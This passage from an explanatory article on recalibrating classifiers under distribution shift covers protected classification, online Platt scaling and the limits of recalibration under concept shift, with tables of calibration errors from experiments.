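where β is 0.5, 1 or 2 and α is −1, 0 or 1. A β of 0.5 corrects predictions that are too extreme, while α raises or lowers all of them. The method's prediction is a weighted average of the functions' outputs, and each new label changes the weights in proportion to the probability that each function gave to the actual outcome.

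Suppose there are only two functions, with equal weights. One leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged, and the other halves its log-odds. If the classifier predicts 90%, the functions give 90% and 75%, and the combined prediction is 82.5%. If the event does not occur, the weights become 0.29 and 0.71, because the functions gave that outcome probabilities of 10% and 25%. The next time the classifier predicts 90%, the combined prediction is 79%.

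The method also keeps redistributing a small part of the weight equally among all the functions, so that a function that did badly earlier can recover quickly. Another part, π, starts on the original predictions and moves to other functions only according to their relative success. The total log loss over the whole sequence can therefore exceed the original classifier's by at most log(1/π), or 0.69 if π is one half.

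The next table gives the average calibration errors from the synthetic experiments with five classifiers, along with the result for handwritten digits.

| Test data | Original | Protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.057 | 0.035 | 39% |
| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.148 | 26% |
| Feature restricted | 0.088 | 0.056 | 36% |
| Class 0 removed | 0.074 | 0.045 | 39% |
| Half the digits rotated by 90° | 0.081 | 0.045 | 44% |

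Errors fell as much without a shift as with one, so part of the benefit came from correcting the classifiers' original errors. Because Petej shuffled the cases, the right correction stayed the same throughout each synthetic test. The results therefore show that the method can learn a fixed correction, but not how well it adapts when the right correction changes.

The limited set of functions probably explains why protection helped least after the label swap. With two classes, the correct prediction for every case was 50%, but the strongest available correction only halves the log-odds, turning a prediction of 96% into 83%, still 33 points too high. XGBoost, whose uncorrected predictions were about that sharp, had a protected error of 0.338.

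Removing class 0 doubled the odds of class 1, which adds 0.69 to every log-odds. The available functions add 0 or 1, so they could approximate the required correction. Logistic regression's error on two classes fell from 0.088 to 0.026.

Petej also tested the method on 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, in their original order. He trained a random forest on the first 10,000 to predict who would open a savings deposit. Customers who opened one became more common later. Protection lowered the log loss on the remaining customers from 0.589 to 0.363 and the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.091. The AUC also rose. No single increasing function could have raised it, but the correction changed over time, so it could raise the predictions for later customers relative to earlier ones.

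#### Online Platt scaling

Online Platt scaling, which Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2023, updates the slope and intercept of a Platt curve after every label, so it can make corrections that a fixed set of functions does not contain. An optional second step, tracking, is meant for errors that do not follow an S-shaped curve. It replaces each prediction with how often the event followed similar predictions in the past. Another option, hedging, guarantees calibration in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

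Petej compared the two approaches on four real datasets, covering bank marketing, credit, customer losses and fetal health. The order of the cases created an artificial covariate shift. These are the average calibration errors over the four datasets.

| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| Platt scaling, fitted once | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
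| Protected classification | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Online Platt scaling with tracking | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging, then protection | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Fitting a Platt curve only once removed about a quarter of the error, while updating it with later labels removed about 70%. Those labels mattered more than the choice of classifier, since all three classifiers had similar errors before and after recalibration. Small differences between the best methods are less certain. The last two rows of results for the credit data are identical for all three classifiers, which may be a copying error.

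Both approaches need outcomes to arrive quickly. A bank learns within days or weeks whether a customer has opened a deposit, but it may take years to learn whether a borrower will default. By then, a correction based on those outcomes may not fit current borrowers.

### What labels cannot bring back

Concept shift is the hardest type to repair because it may be undetectable in unlabelled data. Afrin and Shihab quantify the problem with two targets that look identical without labels. The true probability is 25% in one and 75% in the other, so any prediction is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Target labels remove that uncertainty, but they may not be enough to make the old classifier useful again.

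Recalibration can adjust a model's predictions, but it cannot separate cases that share the same prediction. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk for patients with either of two conditions, and a new treatment lowers the actual risk to 10% for one condition only. If the two groups are equally large, recalibration on the new outcomes lowers the prediction to 25% for both. The model is calibrated again, but its prediction is 15 points too high for patients with the condition the treatment helps and 15 points too low for the others.

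An increasing function cannot correct the order of the predictions either. If the treatment had reduced the first group's risk below that of patients with a prediction of 20%, Platt or temperature scaling would still rank the first group higher. Isotonic regression could at best give both groups the same probability. To correct the ranking, the hospital would have to retrain the model, which requires enough new outcomes to learn how the risk now depends on each condition. The Brier score for the two groups would be 0.188 after recalibration and 0.165 after successful retraining.
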